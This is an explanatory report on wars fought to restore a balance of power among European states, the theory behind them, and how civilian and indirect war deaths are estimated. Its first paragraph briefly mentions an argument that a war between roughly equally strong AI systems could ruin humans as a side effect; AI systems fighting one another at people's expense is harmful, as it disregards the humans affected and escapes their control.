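# Wars fought to restore the balance of power and their toll on bystander populations

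## What it means to restore a balance of power by war

A war to restore the balance of power is one that several states fight to stop another state from dominating them all. Europe's great powers fought such wars against the Habsburg rulers of Austria and Spain in the seventeenth century, against France under the Revolution and Napoleon, and against Germany twice in the twentieth century. Several independent great powers survived each war. Millions of people who had no say in these conflicts died, many from hunger and disease. There is a similar recent argument that a war between AI systems of roughly equal strength could ruin humans as a side effect.

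### Five imaginary powers

A state system is a group of independent states that deal with one another regularly and must take one another into account. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic description in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He thought Europe had once been "a confused heap of detached pieces" whose rulers seldom cared what happened far away, but that resident ambassadors and constant negotiation had since turned it into a single political system.

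Suppose a system has five powers, and one number can express the strength of each (its soldiers, ships, money and so on). A has 30, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. A would beat any one of the others fighting alone, but it cannot give them orders, because B and C together have 45. This is a balance of power, a distribution of strength among independent powers in which none can dictate to the rest. Vattel similarly wrote that in a balance no ruler is able "absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others".

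The definition does not require states to be equally strong. Vattel considered a Europe of equal powers, a scheme some credited to Henry IV of France, and rejected it. He argued that nobody could set it up without injustice and violence, and that trade, industry and royal inheritance would soon upset it.

If A conquers D, it has 45 and the other three have 55 between them. If A then takes E, it has 55 against 45, and B and C cannot stop it even together. A bid for dominance is an attempt, real or feared, by one power to gain control over the other great powers. The definition includes feared attempts because B, C and E have to decide whether to fight before the second conquest, when they cannot yet know whether A is planning one.

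Vattel held that a state's growing strength does not by itself give others a right to attack it; there must also be some sign of a will to oppress. But they need not wait for it to strike first, just as a man in a forest who sees a stranger level a musket at him need not wait for the shot. The right to act early grows with the probability of the danger and the size of the evil, so a modest probability can be enough when a state's survival is at stake. One of Vattel's own cases shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Around 1700, the powers that dreaded Louis XIV of France refused to accept a French prince as king of Spain, even though Spain had invited him. They went to war, the prince kept the throne, and half a century later Vattel concluded that their policy had been "too suspicious".

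A balancing coalition consists of the powers that join forces against a bid for dominance. In the example, B and C can only match A's 45, so they need E, the weakest of the five, to outweigh A. Each of the three would rather the other two did the fighting, and A can offer any of them a share of the spoils for staying out. Vattel complained that great rulers found such partisans all too easily, and later absorbed some of them. The example also makes balancing look easier than it is, because it assumes that allies' strengths add up, that conquered land yields its full strength to the conqueror, and that everyone knows the numbers. In *Europe's Classical Balance of Power*, the historian Edward Gulick (1955) thought that a statesman of 1750 or 1815 could probably estimate a foreign state's power better than one in Gulick's own day.

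If the coalition fights and wins, it can restore the old distribution by pushing A back to 30 and restoring D. It can also let B and C divide D between them, which leaves A with 30, B with 33, C with 27 and E with 10. This is also a balance, because no power can dictate to the rest, but D no longer exists. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland in much the same way in the late eighteenth century. The coalition cannot safely give all of A to B, because B would then have 55. Gulick accordingly lists moderation towards the defeated among the means of keeping a balance, alongside vigilance, alliances and compensation, with coalitions and war at the end of the list.

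A general war is a war that draws in most of the great powers and decides whether one of them will dominate. In *Old Wars Future Wars*, the political scientist Joseph Nye uses a slightly different definition, counting wars that involved a majority of the major powers and caused many battle deaths. He finds ten since the modern state system took shape in Europe some four centuries ago. Only some of the ten changed the ranking of states, and Nye calls those "hegemonic wars", a term he borrows from Robert Gilpin. The definition used here is nearer to Gilpin's. Jack Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, finds wars of this class at least once or twice a century since 1500, and observes that wars among great powers have become rarer while war has become more severe. Both scholars go by deaths in battle, so their measures leave out peasants who starve because an army has eaten the harvest.

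### Three things people call "the balance"

The phrase "balance of power" is notoriously vague. A. E. Campbell and Burns, writing in an encyclopedia of American foreign relations, attribute this to its mixing of description and advice, since a balance is both the condition towards which international life supposedly always tends and one that right-thinking statesmen must work to preserve. This section separates three meanings of the phrase.

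The balance of power can be a fact about strength, whatever anyone intended. In this sense, it exists when A's strength is 30 but not when it is 55.

The balance of power can also be a policy. B's ministers may decide to watch A's growth, subsidise C and go to war if A attacks D. They could instead choose to join A or stay neutral.

Lastly, it can be a supposed tendency of the whole system for other powers to combine and stop any power that threatens to dominate. This is a hypothesis about behaviour, so evidence can count against it. Rome, which Vattel discussed, is a counterexample, because its neighbours never united and fell one after another. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions against a leading power were frequent in Europe but much less so in the global maritime system. At sea, greater concentrations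 of power went with fewer and smaller coalitions, and states more often allied with the leading naval power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Vattel similarly wrote that England's fleets alarmed nobody because the nation seemed "cured of the rage for conquest". The tendency therefore looks specific to Europe and to threats of territorial conquest, and is unlikely to be a general law.

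The three meanings affect one another. Campbell and Burns describe a loop in which statesmen work towards a balance because they believe one will form anyway, and their efforts make it form more readily. Richard Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, adds that belief in the theory could in principle keep the peace by itself, because if every great power expects a coalition to meet any bid for dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. Napoleon and Hitler still tried, and overwhelming coalitions defeated them.

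A general war is ambiguous evidence of whether the balance of power works. The expectation of a coalition has failed to deter a bid for dominance, but if the coalition wins, the policy has succeeded and a balance may return. Someone who says in 1815 that "the balance worked" and someone who says that "the balance broke down" can both be right, because they are using the phrase in different senses. Confusing the balance as a tendency with the balance as a policy does more harm. Believing that a balance was bound to re-form can make the war that restored it look like something that merely happened, when particular governments decided on it.

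### Why peace comes second

In a common version of balance-of-power theory, which Schroeder (1975) summarizes in *The "Balance of Power" System*, working for an equilibrium is the best way to prevent violent conflict and protect each state's independence where independent states live close together. Every general war is a failure under this version because balancing is supposed to prevent violent conflict.

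Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, separated the two benefits and ranked them. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull argues that states with no government above them pursue certain common goals. The first is preserving the system and society of states itself. The independence of individual states comes next, then peace, and then the goals of any social life, such as limiting violence and keeping promises. When these goals conflict, the higher one takes priority, so states may sacrifice the independence of one member (D in the example, or Poland) to preserve the system, and they may sacrifice peace to preserve either the system or their own independence.

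*The Balance of Power and International Order* (Bull, 1977) credits the balance with three services, and peace is not one of them. The general balance has prevented one state from turning the whole system into a world empire, local balances have shielded weak states from strong neighbours, and both kinds of balance have given diplomacy, international law and other institutions the conditions they need. The chief function of the balance is "not to preserve peace, but to preserve the system of states itself", according to a passage from the book transcribed in Saass22 Wiki's study notes, *632/5 The Anarchical Society*. Keeping the balance therefore requires war when nothing else can check a potentially dominant state. It often requires breaking international law too, even though the law depends on the balance to exist. Bull counts war among the institutions of the society of states because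 states use it to enforce order, even though it is also a breakdown of order.

Little (2014) argues in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that Bull starts by claiming the balance supports the other institutions, but his analysis ends up showing that they support the balance just as much. If Little is right, a war for the balance does harm that the simple ranking leaves out, because a long enough war damages the diplomacy and law on which the next balance will rest. Still, the ranking fits what statesmen did better than the two-benefit version does, because governments that valued peace as highly as independence would have had little reason to keep forming coalitions against France.

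When preserving the system is the test, a balance can work as intended while very many people die. If the war destroys a third of everything each of the five powers has, their strengths fall to 20, 16.7, 13.3, 10 and 6.7. A still holds 30 percent of the total, and B and C can still stop it, so the balance as defined above has not changed. It depends on proportions, and losses spread evenly across the powers do not affect those. Losses among bystanders, people whom a war harms though they neither fight in it nor belong to a state that chose it, do not affect the balance either, unless they weaken one power more than another. The period in which the doctrine developed may help explain why it leaves these losses out. The encyclopedia article *Balance of Power* dates the doctrine's classic statements to a time when foreign policy was largely a matter for rulers, who could use their states' capacity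 for war for their own aggrandizement. Under the doctrine, rulers restrained one another, and their subjects were part of the strength on each side.

Bull's ranking does not imply that a balance of power needs regular wars. Vattel thought the most effective protection was a firm defensive league of the weaker states. He also recommended that they grant one another trading privileges and withhold them from the power they feared, which injures nobody's rights. Nor does the ranking show that any particular war fought in the name of the balance was necessary, as the quarrel over the Spanish throne illustrates, or that the system was worth the lives lost. Bull would not have claimed that it was without argument, since he holds in the same book that order among all mankind has primary value and order among states matters only as a means to it. By that standard, a balance maintained through ruinous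 human losses may have failed the people it covered even though it served their states.

### The four wars

Historians disagree about which wars belong in the top class. Nye's minimum list, which supplies the dates below, has four. It counts the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars as one struggle, although the Napoleonic Wars proper began in 1803. The third column gives the power that each coalition feared. A listing there does not mean that the fear was sound or that victory restored a balance. The coalitions were also less stable than the table suggests. Austria and Prussia sent troops to Russia with Napoleon in 1812 and fought against him the following year. Italy was formally allied with Germany when the First World War began, but entered it on the other side. The Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he invaded in June 1941.

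| War | Dates | Power feared | Main members of the coalition | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | The Habsburgs of Austria and Spain | Protestant German princes, the Dutch Republic, Denmark, Sweden, France | Peace of Westphalia (1648); France and Spain fought on until 1659 |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | 1792–1815 | France | Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia, in changing combinations | Treaties of Paris (1814 and 1815) and the Congress of Vienna (1814–1815) |
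| First World War | 1914–1918 | Germany, allied with Austria-Hungary | France, Russia (until the Bolshevik government made peace in March 1918), Britain, Italy from 1915, the United States from 1917 | Treaty of Versailles with Germany (1919) and separate treaties with its allies |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | Germany in Europe, Japan in Asia | Britain, France, China, the Soviet Union and the United States from 1941 | Surrender and Allied occupation of Germany and Japan (1945); treaties with Italy (1947) and Japan (1951); no final treaty on Germany until 1990 |

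## Whether the great wars did restore a balance

A war counts here as having restored the balance of power if it meets three tests: one power had come close to dominating the others, or its rivals widely feared that it would; a coalition fought to stop it; and the settlement left several great powers independent. These tests are lenient because a war can pass them even if the balance would have survived without it. For example, a war that began and ended with the same five independent powers can pass even if it achieved nothing. The tests also set no minimum for how long the new balance must last, which matters a great deal for the 1919 settlement.

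### The Spanish succession and the treaties of Utrecht

The clearest case is the War of the Spanish Succession, which is not among the four wars in the table. Charles II of Spain died childless in November 1700, leaving Spain, Naples, Milan, the southern Netherlands, and colonies in America and Asia. *The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (Oxford University Press, 2014) recounts that France, Britain and the Dutch Republic had twice signed treaties to partition this inheritance peacefully. Charles's will instead left everything to Philip of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France, or to Archduke Charles of Austria if Louis refused. Louis accepted, and in December 1700 he confirmed that Philip also kept his place in line for the French throne.

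Britain, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs fought France for more than a decade over a possible union of France and Spain under one king. The Anglo-French peace treaty, reprinted in PrimaryDocuments.ca's *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713*, states their reason, that the "security and liberties of Europe" could not bear such a union. Britain had an obvious interest in that wording, but Louis XIV also called the fear of a union "the principal cause of the war" in his letters attached to the treaty.

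The fear was reasonable by 1712. Several of Louis's heirs had died, and only one small great-grandson stood between Philip and the French crown. Louis offered Philip a choice between keeping Spain and taking lesser lands along with his French rights. Philip chose Spain and renounced France for himself and his descendants, while the French princes renounced Spain. His renunciation also barred the Austrian Habsburgs from inheriting Spain, on the ground that their possessions would make them "formidable". That clause was aimed at the coalition's own candidate, Archduke Charles, who had become emperor in 1711. Putting him on the Spanish throne would have joined two great inheritances, much like the union the coalition was fighting to prevent. Britain reached a secret preliminary agreement with France in late 1711 and then pushed its reluctant Dutch allies into a peace conference.

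Philip kept Spain and its colonies, and Austria took most of the Spanish lands in Italy and the Low Countries. Britain gained Newfoundland, Acadia and the Hudson Bay territory from France. In Article 2 of their own treaty, Britain and Spain agreed that peace in Europe depended on preserving the balance of power. The settlement also gave Britain a thirty-year contract to ship enslaved Africans to Spanish America, and so decided who would profit from the trade in people who had no part in the war.

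The war meets all three tests, though there are reasons not to make too much of this. According to Oxford University Press, later treaties of the century seldom mentioned the balance, and nearly always in connection with a royal succession. An agreement among the powers could now legally override a dynasty's rules of inheritance, a large change in a Europe built on inheritance. France and Britain jointly upheld the arrangement until 1740. *Utrecht, Peace of (1713)*, an encyclopedia article, more cautiously describes the balance as a shared objective, "if not a reality". The case is also weaker because the war ended in a division of the Spanish lands, and the powers had twice agreed to divide them before the fighting started.

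### The Thirty Years' War

Historians disagree about why the Thirty Years' War was fought. In the balance-of-power interpretation, the Habsburgs of Vienna and Madrid threatened to surround France and bring Germany under one ruler, and Sweden and France intervened to stop them. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, sees the war as a struggle over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire, which included modern Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic and had jurisdiction over northern Italy. Wilson argues that the war was neither inevitable nor a religious conflict. It lasted thirty years because the issues were hard to settle and everyone involved put their own interests first.

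Some of the evidence fits either reading. In 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to give back the church lands they had taken since 1552, and Sweden invaded the following year. This could be a constitutional quarrel over who had authority to settle disputed property within the Empire, or the moment when an emperor looked likely to command all of Germany. The two readings probably fit different stages of the war. It began in 1618 as a revolt in Bohemia, and the fears of outside powers mattered more as it spread. Catholic France openly joined the Protestant side in 1635, which is hard to explain by either religion or the Empire's constitution.

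Most of the belligerents probably did not think they were defending a balance. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, finds that the concept became public enough for use in political controversies only in the mid-seventeenth century. Some advisers did think this way earlier. When Francis Bacon argued for war with Spain in 1624, he wrote approvingly of monarchs who would respond to any seizure of territory to "set the balance of Europe upright again" (cited in *The Balance of Power in International Law*, 1979).

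The coalition was loose as well. Lutheran Saxony helped the emperor against Bohemia, joined Sweden against him in 1631 and made peace with him in 1635. Denmark fought the emperor in the 1620s and fought Sweden in the 1640s.

The Peace of Westphalia left the Habsburgs with Austria, Bohemia and the imperial title. It also confirmed the German princes' right to make foreign alliances, provided these were not directed against the emperor or the Empire. Sweden and France gained territory, and Spain recognised Dutch independence. The war therefore left a balance among several independent powers, none of which could dictate to the others, although only some of those fighting had been trying to create one. But by 1668 England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden had formed an alliance to check France, Sweden's old partner.

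### Napoleon and the Congress of Vienna

Napoleon came much closer to dominating Europe than the Habsburgs had. In *General Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge history of the Napoleonic Wars, Forrest describes how Napoleon imposed harsh terms on Prussia at Tilsit in 1807 and tried to push Russia out of central Europe. Tsar Alexander became convinced that peace with France was impossible as long as Napoleon ruled, and Forrest thinks he was probably right. Austria went to war with France again in 1809 and lost at Wagram.

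The allies needed seven coalitions to defeat France, partly because they wanted different things. Britain cared about colonies and naval supremacy at least as much as about the balance on the continent. Russia, Austria and Prussia were more interested in keeping what they had taken from Poland than in a barrier along the Rhine. Some German princes accepted crowns from Napoleon in exchange for loyalty. Schroeder collected evidence that states in the aggregate do not balance. A critic in *Correspondence* (1995) accused him of conceptual errors but still thought this finding important.

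The sixth coalition, which forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814, stated its purpose more explicitly. *The Balance of Power in International Law* finds balance-of-power language in the alliances signed at Reichenbach and Teplitz in 1813 and at Chaumont in March 1814, and in a secret article of the first Peace of Paris.

Under that peace, France kept roughly its 1792 borders and paid no indemnity. After Napoleon's return and his defeat at Waterloo, a second treaty reduced France to its 1790 borders, required it to pay 700 million francs and stationed an allied army there for up to five years. France was still a great power. At the Congress of Vienna, Prussia gained the Rhineland and part of Saxony, Austria gained Lombardy and Venetia, and Russia gained most of the Polish state that Napoleon had set up. The Congress joined Belgium to the Netherlands to create a stronger state on France's northern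 border.

The bargaining over these gains nearly split the victors. Russia wanted almost all of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's first abdication and with the Congress still in session, Britain and Austria balanced against their own wartime allies by signing a secret alliance with France. Russia and Prussia then settled for less.

Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia all remained independent, and no general war followed until 1914. This war is the strongest example of the four, because the danger was real, the sixth coalition stated its aim, and the balance lasted. But that balance harmed the Poles, whose country stayed divided.

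### The First World War

No power had overrun its neighbours by July 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary faced France and Russia, with Britain leaning towards France, and neither side could be confident of beating the other. *The elusive explanation* (1989) reviews the long dispute over why they fought anyway.

The German historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany's leaders chose a preventive war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera put more weight on a "cult of the offensive", an exaggerated faith in attack. If attacking is easy, the side that mobilises first gains an advantage, and a state that expects to become weaker has reason to fight now. Van Evera thought rigid war plans, tight alliances and Britain's failure to deter Germany would have been less dangerous without this belief. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued that the powers began with limited contests over colonies and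 prestige, but the arms and threats they used looked just like preparations for conquest, so their rivals armed and tightened their alliances. *The elusive explanation* objects that Snyder mistakes pauses for compromise, because an expansionist state had chosen the conflict and never gave up its purpose.

If Fischer is right, the coalition stopped a real bid for dominance, but if the war came mainly from misjudgement, it was responding to a feared one. A war against a feared bid still fits the definition used here, but "restore" is then the wrong word, because a balance existed in July 1914 and the war destroyed it. In a lecture published in 1926, Christian Lange, a Norwegian advocate of international organisation, blamed the balance itself, calling the catastrophe "only the logical result of the policy of equilibrium".

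The 1919 settlement is easier to judge. The Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had collapsed, but several great powers were still independent, so the war nominally passes the last test. However, Germany kept about nine-tenths of its population, and a group of small states had replaced Austria-Hungary. Soviet Russia had no part in the treaty, and the United States Senate refused to ratify it, which left Britain and France to enforce it. President Woodrow Wilson had not wanted to restore the old system, and had called for "not a balance of power, but a community of power". Neither a balance nor a community of power lasted, and in 1939 Germany was again at war with Britain and France.

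### The Second World War

The danger in 1942 is much harder to dispute. Germany and its allies held most of the continent from the Atlantic to the Volga, and Japan held much of eastern China and Southeast Asia. Yet the coalition had been slow to form. The Soviet Union entered the war against Germany only in 1941, after Germany invaded it, and the United States entered later that year, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war.

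Both countries lay at or beyond the edge of the old European system. The historian Ludwig Dehio thought this was the usual pattern. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) summarises his argument that Europe kept its balance because new powers on its margins, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against whichever state was rising at the centre. If Dehio was right, Europe's balance depended on outside powers rather than correcting itself, and a system that covers the whole world has no outside powers to draw on.

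Those reserves saved the system but also changed it. In 1945 the victors occupied Germany and Japan, Britain and France were exhausted, and the Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues would call the result a balance, since they count a system with two leading powers as balanced. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could dictate to the other. But a European statesman of 1815 would hardly have seen a restored balance in a continent split between two superpowers. The war stopped two bids for dominance but also ended the European balance. No general war has followed, though nuclear weapons may explain that better than the settlement does.

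### What "kept the system intact" can mean

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) use game theory to work out when a group of states with no government above them is stable. They distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

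Suppose a treaty among the five imaginary powers moves 5 units of strength from A to E. All five still exist, but the system lacks resource stability because resources shifted by agreement or force rather than through growth. If B and C divide D between them, it also lacks system stability.

All of the great wars changed the distribution of resources. The settlements at Utrecht and Vienna largely redistributed territory. The wars did better at preserving states, but mostly the great powers, all of which survived in 1648, 1713 and 1815. Smaller states did worse. Napoleon abolished the Republic of Venice in 1797, and the Congress of Vienna confirmed its territory as Austrian instead of restoring the republic. Austria-Hungary, a great power, disappeared in 1918. After the Second World War, Germany and Japan lost their sovereignty for years, and the Soviet Union kept Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania,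 which it had annexed in 1940.

Strictly speaking, a general war shows that the system lacks stability, because states in a conqueror's path risk losing their sovereignty even if they end up keeping it. Bull must therefore have meant something weaker when he wrote that the balance preserves the system of states, namely that enough great powers survive to keep any one of them from ruling the rest. The European wars did achieve that.

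### Does near-equality cause the next war?

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), implies that restoring a balance makes war more likely. Organski thought the risk was higher when rival groups of states were close to equal in strength, and lowest when the satisfied states were much stronger than the dissatisfied ones. The attacker would usually be a strong, dissatisfied state that was still weaker than the other side but catching up.

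To see why, suppose A has 30 and B has 20, and B resents the rules A has set for trade and territory. B puts up with them because it would lose a war, but if it grows to 29, it might win. A can also see that B may soon have 35, and B cannot easily promise to stay as accommodating as it is now. Both therefore have more reason to fight than when the gap was wide. On this view, a settlement that leaves the great powers nearly equal also makes another war between them more likely.

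Kaufman and colleagues test balance-of-power theory, which is about whether one state comes to control the system. They treat power transition theory, which is about whether pairs of states stay at peace, as a separate theory. Both could be true, since nearly equal power among states could keep Europe free of an empire while also causing frequent wars.

The wars give the theory mixed support. Its standard example, the rivalry between Britain and a rising Germany before 1914, fits reasonably well. The War of the Spanish Succession fits badly, since it began with the Spanish king's death and his will. The century after Vienna is also hard for any simple version of the theory to explain, because five great powers, none of them able to dominate the continent, avoided a general war for 99 years. Organski's condition about discontent may explain much of this, since France had less reason to overturn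 the settlement of 1815 than Germany had to overturn that of 1919. The evidence is also limited, because nearly all the cases in this literature are European and later than the 1820s, as Xinru Ma and David Kang (2024) point out.

### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Balance-of-power theory has the same weakness. Scholars built it to explain modern Europe, so modern Europe cannot show that it holds anywhere else. A group of nine scholars went looking for other evidence. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, put the theory to the test in a journal article, and the book edited by Kaufman and colleagues contains eight case studies:

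- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BCE
- the Greek city-states and Persia, fifth century BCE
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome, around 200 BCE
- ancient India, about 600–232 BCE
- ancient China
- the Roman constitution and Rome's expansion
- the Americas, 1400–1800 CE
- East Asia, 1300–1900 CE

The theory predicts that states will balance against any power that threatens to dominate, so most systems should have two or more leading powers most of the time. The researchers counted a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours stayed free. By that standard Rome dominated its system, although the Parthians and the German tribes remained independent. They write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also looked for signs that states had tried to balance, in case the theory was right about behaviour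 and wrong only about results.

Balancing could fail in many ways. Threatened states left the fighting to one another or joined the conqueror for a share of the gains, as B, C and E might in the example. They could also misjudge whom to fear, and clear the way for a new master by helping to bring down the old one. Conquerors bribed officials and played factions against each other inside the states they meant to attack. A threatened ruler could copy the conqueror's reforms, but these usually hurt powerful people at home, who resisted them. An empire that could govern conquered land well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it became stronger with each conquest, and so harder to stop.

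One reply is that the theory was only meant for certain conditions. Levy and Thompson, for example, confine it to Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems. The eight cases make it less likely that the theory extends beyond Europe, because most of them were land systems whose members bordered one another, and dominance was still the common result. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics, though a weak version of the theory might survive.

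The study also limits what we can conclude from the European wars. Historians describe the wars against Louis XIV and Napoleon as wars for the balance of power because both conquerors failed. The Chinese state of Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BCE, and its campaigns are now known as wars of unification. A list of wars that restored a balance leaves out the coalitions that lost, so it cannot show how often fighting for a balance works.

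## Bystanders, enemy civilians and intended victims

The tests for a restored balance cover only the powers, so they leave out how many people died. Historians who count the dead usually give one number for soldiers and another for civilians, and the civilian number combines very different groups of people. The historian Antoine Prost collected estimates for the First World War in his encyclopedia entry *War Losses* (1914-1918-online, 2014). Those for civilian deaths in the Ottoman Empire range from 2 million to 4.2 million. The highest includes both Armenians killed by their own government and people who starved, and Prost thinks such figures probably include victims of the 1918 influenza as well. The total doesn't show who these people were or whether anyone meant to kill them.

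### Four terms and some test cases

A bystander, as before, neither fights in the war nor belongs to a state that chose it. An enemy civilian does not fight but belongs to a state at war. Collateral harm is a side effect of fighting. Harm to people who do not fight is intended when it is the purpose or method of an operation. Both bystanders and enemy civilians can suffer either kind of harm.

Harm to noncombatants is intended if the operation would have failed had they all escaped unhurt, and collateral if it would still have succeeded. An air force can achieve its aim in bombing a bridge even if no villager dies, so any such deaths are collateral. But when an army starves a town so that the townspeople will force the garrison to surrender, the plan fails if they have plenty to eat, so their hunger is intended. The deaths at the bridge are collateral even if the commander knew that villagers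 would die, because he gains nothing from their deaths, though this does not make them excusable.

After Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, a shopkeeper in occupied Brussels was an enemy civilian because her state was at war. She was also a bystander because Belgium had not chosen the war. Where both terms fit, this report uses "bystander" because it is more informative. Belgium had refused to let the German army through, but resisting an invasion does not count here as choosing war, since a state could then stay out of a war only by submitting.

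Porters whom a colonial government forces to carry an army's supplies are harder to classify. They do not fight, but they live under an empire that chose the war, and the army could not move without them. They count as bystanders here because neither they nor their colony had any say in the decision to go to war, although this uses the word "belongs" loosely.

A woman filling shells in a German factory in 1943 is an enemy civilian. *Rain of Ruin*, an Asian Review of Books review of a book on the bombing of Japan, sets out the case for treating her as a target. The argument is that the army depends on factories and factories need workers, so the labour force might be a legitimate military objective. This argument is more convincing while she is at her bench than when she is asleep at home, and it would apply equally to the farmers who feed her. The harm to her is collateral if bombers kill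 her while aiming at the factory, but intended if they aim at the streets where she lives to keep her from working. The person at the next bench might be a Pole doing forced labour, so the same bomb could kill both an enemy civilian and a bystander.

The term "enemy civilian" cannot imply guilt, because it includes people with no influence over a government, such as a hungry child in Berlin in 1917. A hungry child in Athens in 1941 was equally powerless but was a bystander. Whether the harm to either child was intended depends on what the people who cut off the food were trying to achieve.

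### How to count people who did not die in battle

Armies count their own dead because they need to know how many men they have left. Even these figures depend on which deaths are included. The Ottoman total for the First World War more than doubles if it includes the roughly 467,000 soldiers who died of disease. Prost points out that no office anywhere registered which civilian deaths the war had caused.

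Deaths in war are direct when they come from violence, such as shelling or a massacre, and indirect when they come from the hunger, disease, cold or lack of medical care that war brings. In its guidance, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM 2018) says that most deaths attributable to crises appear to be indirect, with exceptions for very intense wars such as the recent ones in Syria and Iraq. It adds that past surveys have largely failed to measure deaths among the elderly.

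Indirect deaths are hard to identify one by one, because a man who dies of typhus in a besieged town might have caught it in peacetime. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected had there been no war:

excess deaths = actual deaths − (baseline death rate × population × years)

Suppose a province with a constant population of one million records 25,000 deaths a year during a four-year war, or 100,000 in all. Two historians accept this count but make different, reasonable assumptions about how many people would have died without the war. The first uses the province's death rate from the last years of peace, 18 per 1,000 a year, which gives 72,000 expected deaths and a war toll of 28,000. The second thinks those years were unusually healthy and uses the average for the surrounding region, 22 per 1,000, which gives 88,000 expected deaths and a toll of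 12,000.

The baseline also changes the share of deaths that seem to have been indirect. If soldiers killed 8,000 people outright, a baseline of 18 leaves 20,000 indirect deaths, or 71 percent of the toll, while a baseline of 22 leaves 4,000, or 33 percent.

The economist Michael Spagat thinks neither kind of baseline is very plausible. He notes in *Estimating the Human Costs of War* that many countries are healthier or sicker than their neighbours whether or not they go to war, and that not every change in mortality during a war is due to the war. A drought may start a war and also kill people directly, and the usual calculation would attribute both sets of deaths to the war.

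The dispute over deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo resembles the example of the invented province. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, measured 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people a month during the war there and compared this with the sub-Saharan African average of 1.5. Critics preferred a baseline of 2.0, which cuts the excess death rate from 0.6 to 0.1. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) supported the 1.5 baseline and cited a rate of 1.3 from the 1984 census. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, thought the 1.5 baseline too low and cited a rate of about 1.6 from the same census.

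Published tolls for 1998 to 2007 range from 0.2 million to the committee's 5.4 million. The baseline explains part of the gap. The committee also applied the results of its early surveys, which covered mainly the war zones in the east, to the whole country. Kapend and colleagues estimated 1 to 1.9 million deaths and recommended that researchers publish a range instead of a single best figure. *Human Security Report*, which Spagat cites, proposed abandoning estimates of excess deaths except where the data are unusually rich. Historians of older wars could hardly do that without giving up on counting indirect deaths.

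### Totals for the four wars

Some of the ranges in the table rest on poor evidence. For the Thirty Years' War, Wilson estimates that 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died, most of the civilians from hunger and disease. The Holy Roman Empire lost at least a fifth of its population, a far larger share than Europe lost in either world war. Helfferich (2023), in *Coping with Life during the Thirty Years’ War (1618–1648)*, gives the current consensus as a loss of 15 to 35 percent. Such losses can include people who fled and children who were never born, so they are not equivalent to death tolls.

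The figures for the Napoleonic Wars come from a Fandom wiki page that gives no source for its ranges of 2.5 to 3.5 million military deaths and 0.75 to 3 million civilian deaths. They start in 1803, so they leave out the first eleven years of the struggle. The page also reports a higher overall range of 5 to 7 million deaths from the historian Charles Esdaile.

Prost counts just over 10 million military dead in the First World War. The lowest civilian estimates he lists for each state add up to about 5.8 million deaths, and the highest add up to about 11 million. He calls these civilian numbers suppositions and thinks some of the larger ones are absurd, including the 600,000 for France, so the lower end is more believable.

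Estimates of deaths in the Second World War used to be around 50 to 55 million. According to HistClo's *World War II bombing*, a page on an amateur history site, they have risen to 70 to 85 million mainly because they now include disease and famine. Estimates of military deaths are usually 21 to 25 million, so civilians would make up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the dead.

| War | Total deaths | Civilian share | Main weakness |
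|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | At least 5 million | About 64% | Estimates of the population loss vary by more than a factor of two |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1803–1815 | 3.25–6.5 million | 18–55% | Ranges without a source; omits 1792–1802 |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | About 16–21 million | 37–52% | Civilian figures conjectural; probably include influenza |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–85 million | Roughly 64–75% | Depends on how many famine and disease deaths count |

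The rows are hard to compare. Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* warns that historical studies vary greatly in reliability and in how they count deaths. None of the totals separates bystanders from enemy civilians, or collateral from intended harm, so those distinctions have to come from particular cases.

### The blockade of Germany

In August 1914 Britain and France closed the sea routes to Germany. Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2020) describes how their aim widened. The first lists of forbidden cargo covered arms and explosives, and food only if it was bound for the armed forces. That autumn the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians. In February 1915 Germany declared that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, and the next month the Allies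 banned all goods travelling to or from Germany. By autumn 1916 Britain had persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports to Germany, and a policy of "starving Germany" was beginning to take effect.

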